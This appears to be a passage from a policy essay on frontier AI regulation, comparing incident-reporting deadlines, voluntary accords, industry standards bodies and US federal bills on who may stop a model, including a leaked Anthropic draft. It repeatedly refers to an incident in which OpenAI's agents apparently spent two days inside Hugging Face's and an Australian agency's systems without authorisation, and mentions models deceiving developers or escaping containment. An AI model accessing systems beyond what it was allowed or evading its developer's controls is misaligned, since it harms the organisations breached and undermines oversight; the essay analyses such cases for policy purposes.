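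A reporting deadline that runs from the time of access would be unfair to a company that could not have known about the access, but one that runs from discovery rewards a company for not looking. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to discover the access, which is more than half of the total delay whichever August date is used. A shorter reporting deadline would not have reduced the time before discovery. Only better monitoring or an earlier search of the logs could have done so, and a law intended to bring earlier notice has to require those as well.

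A reporting clock can also start later than discovery. If it starts when the company determines that an event was a reportable incident, a three-week legal review delays the deadline by three weeks. The 2025 version of New York's bill addressed this by also starting the clock when a developer learned facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. This is a better rule because an official can check the company's alerts and messages to see what it knew.

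Timing matters only if the law covers the event, and the Australian breach may fall outside all the rules in the table. California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls counts if this materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to produce such behaviour. An AI agent that quietly reads an agency's files might meet none of these conditions.

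The EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt. But the AI Act applies to models that a company has placed on the European market, so a breach by an unreleased research model might not be covered. Zvi Mowshowitz complains on his blog, thezvi, that the breach of Hugging Face would not meet the American thresholds for damage or deaths even though any reasonable person would expect a company to report it.

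These laws also require the developer to notify a government office, but they don't require it to notify the victim. California's emergency office could have received a report on time in August while the Australian agency still didn't know about the breach. An agency that doesn't know about a breach can't change its passwords or check what the intruder took.

OpenAI has proposed a rule that fits the case better. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), called for prompt written notice to an organisation when a model bypasses the organisation's security without authorisation and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. The rule would apply during development and testing, including to unreleased models. It would still need to replace "prompt" with a set number of days. Lehane published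 the proposal on 9 September, the day before OpenAI notified the Australian agency.

### The White House accord and industry standards

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures are much the same as those a management-based law would require, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that neglects its audit risks only bad publicity and the president's disapproval.

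The accord continues the administration's earlier approach. An executive order in June required agencies to develop a framework under which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

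Developers also plan to set their own standards. Lehane said that OpenAI would work with other frontier developers on a voluntary effort, with or without government support, starting with how to monitor models for misbehaviour. He presented this as an addition to federal law. A standards body run by developers could act faster than Congress, and its members would know which kinds of monitoring work. But they would also share an interest in standards that all of them could meet cheaply.

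Other industries have had mixed results with such bodies. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. A poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums, and the government's nuclear regulator can still act if the operators' efforts fail.

The American chemical industry started a similar programme, Responsible Care, but for years had no effective way to punish members who ignored it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable firms outside the programme. The programme may not have caused this, since some members may have joined partly to improve a bad reputation. A standards body for AI would have more effect if it could inspect its members, publish the results and expel them, and if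 expelled members lost benefits such as insurance or government contracts.

### Federal proposals

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI, though there were several proposals. In June OpenAI published a blueprint that favours "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar safeguards and Congress later turns them into a national law (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In the same week Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft combined incident reports and whistleblower protection with independent verification of developers' safeguards, and would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A federal AI centre would administer the system of verifiers, according to the legal research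 institute LawAI.

The frontier part of that draft grew into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the two representatives introduced in July. Other bills followed, and they differ most in how the government could stop a model.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | How |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Commerce Secretary | The order comes first. The developer can then demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify it. |
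| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Department of Homeland Security | The department orders a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. |
| Anthropic's draft (leaked in October) | Federal judge in Washington, DC | The Commerce Secretary has to persuade the judge first. |
| American AI Security Act (November) | Reviewers at the National Security Agency | They examine a model for 30 days before release, or 60 if they extend the review. Release generally depends on following their recommendations. |

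Penalties under these bills would be much larger than under state law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists a maximum penalty of $10 million per violation per day for breaking the act's rules on emergency orders, and wilful violations would be crimes. Defying an emergency order under the AI Kill Switch Act could cost $20 million a day.

The AI Kill Switch Act also has gaps in coverage. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach of Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside red-teaming and other structured testing. The July breach could fall outside the bill on both counts. Excluding misbehaviour inside a sealed test makes sense, since tests are meant to find it, but a better version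 of the bill would end the exclusion once the model reaches a system outside the test.

The American AI Security Act provides for a government review before release, so it would also miss harm during training and internal use. To prevent delays, the Act lets the developer release the model if the government doesn't finish its review in time. An agency short of specialists could therefore approve a dangerous model by default.

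Congress also has to decide what happens to state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would instead make the federal rules a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but letting states keep stricter ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Someone would have to decide which of two laws was stricter. For example, New York gives companies less time to report an incident, while Illinois requires an audit.

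Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes stricter rules more likely. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) count at least 259 Democratic seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so a law that Trump opposes would need substantial Republican support. Obernolte had not yet agreed to Trahan's changes.

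### Anthropic's draft bill and the power to block models

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments to have legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". The company had just published a fuller proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which said states should keep full authority to legislate unless Congress passed a strong federal law.

That month, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the government now had the power and will to stop a model, but no clear answer on who should decide or what evidence should be enough.

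In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had quietly shown to congressional offices. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that a model could be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could request an order blocking a model, and the draft would bar all other federal agencies from suspending one.

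Rob Wiblin, who had criticised Anthropic for promoting the bill in private, also thinks the power would be very hard to use. He says the Commerce Secretary would have to sign a detailed case explaining how and when the model could cause catastrophic harm, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would not have to defer to the department's expertise. Each order would expire after 45 days, and renewal would mean proving the case again, so the department would have to win nine times to keep a dangerous model out of use for a year.

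The imminence requirement excludes some of the worst risks. A 10% chance that a model will kill a million people next year amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, but it fits the draft's conditions much less well than a near-certain attack this week that would kill 60 people. Wiblin doubts that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would qualify.

Nathan Calvin, another critic thezvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that the judge would have to consider the harm an order does to the developer but would not have to consider the harm it prevents. He also reads the draft as taking away state courts' power to suspend dangerous models. Wiblin notes that the clause about this power isn't connected to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so as written the states would keep it. Both think the drafters meant to remove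 the power.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI was more favourable, calling the draft a "pretty reasonable" bill and crediting Anthropic with offering more than its competitors. He preferred its rules on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act, but thought it weaker than that Act on emergency shutdown and on the government's power to write detailed rules. He also criticised it for not requiring auditors to have a government licence. Like the factories in Gujarat, developers could choose and pay their own evaluators, provided that payment didn't depend on the result. Bullock expects that, without licensing, auditors will compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits.

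Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the general approach. He wants courts to act quickly in an emergency and the standard of proof to be low enough for the government to halt a model when needed, but he also thinks this power needs protection against abuse. He pointed out that the draft took its thresholds for harm from California law and would let a court halt internal use of a model as well as its release. The draft would also require developers to report when a model breaks out of containment and gains access to outside systems, which would cover a breach like the Australian one.

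Cimino promised to reconsider the thresholds, look for ways to stop developers shopping around for lenient evaluators, and rewrite the part on state laws. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, instead attacked the draft's definition of a frontier model, which he thought could cover much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

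Anthropic has reason to fear that officials would abuse a broad power. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its models four months later. Wiblin accepts that hostile officials could use such a power to extract political concessions from the company while ignoring dangerous research elsewhere. Requiring a judge's consent makes this harder.

But it also makes the government slower. OpenAI's agents spent two days inside Hugging Face's systems in July. A department could easily have taken longer if it first had to collect evidence, rule out every milder measure and persuade a judge. Mowshowitz argues that the government should be able to stop a model first and defend the decision in court soon afterwards, because the worst mistakes with AI can't be undone. The same reasoning supports letting one employee stop a training run but requiring several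 to restart it. The FRONTIER Act comes close to what Mowshowitz proposes. A law could limit abuse by making the first order expire within days unless a judge extends it, so that a hostile official could interrupt a company's business but not shut it down.

Letting only one official petition the court creates the opposite danger, that nobody acts. A Commerce Secretary might hesitate because the president favours the company or opposes AI regulation in general. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court, so an order would no longer depend on one person's willingness to act. This would also bring more unfounded cases, but the judge could dismiss those before they did much harm.
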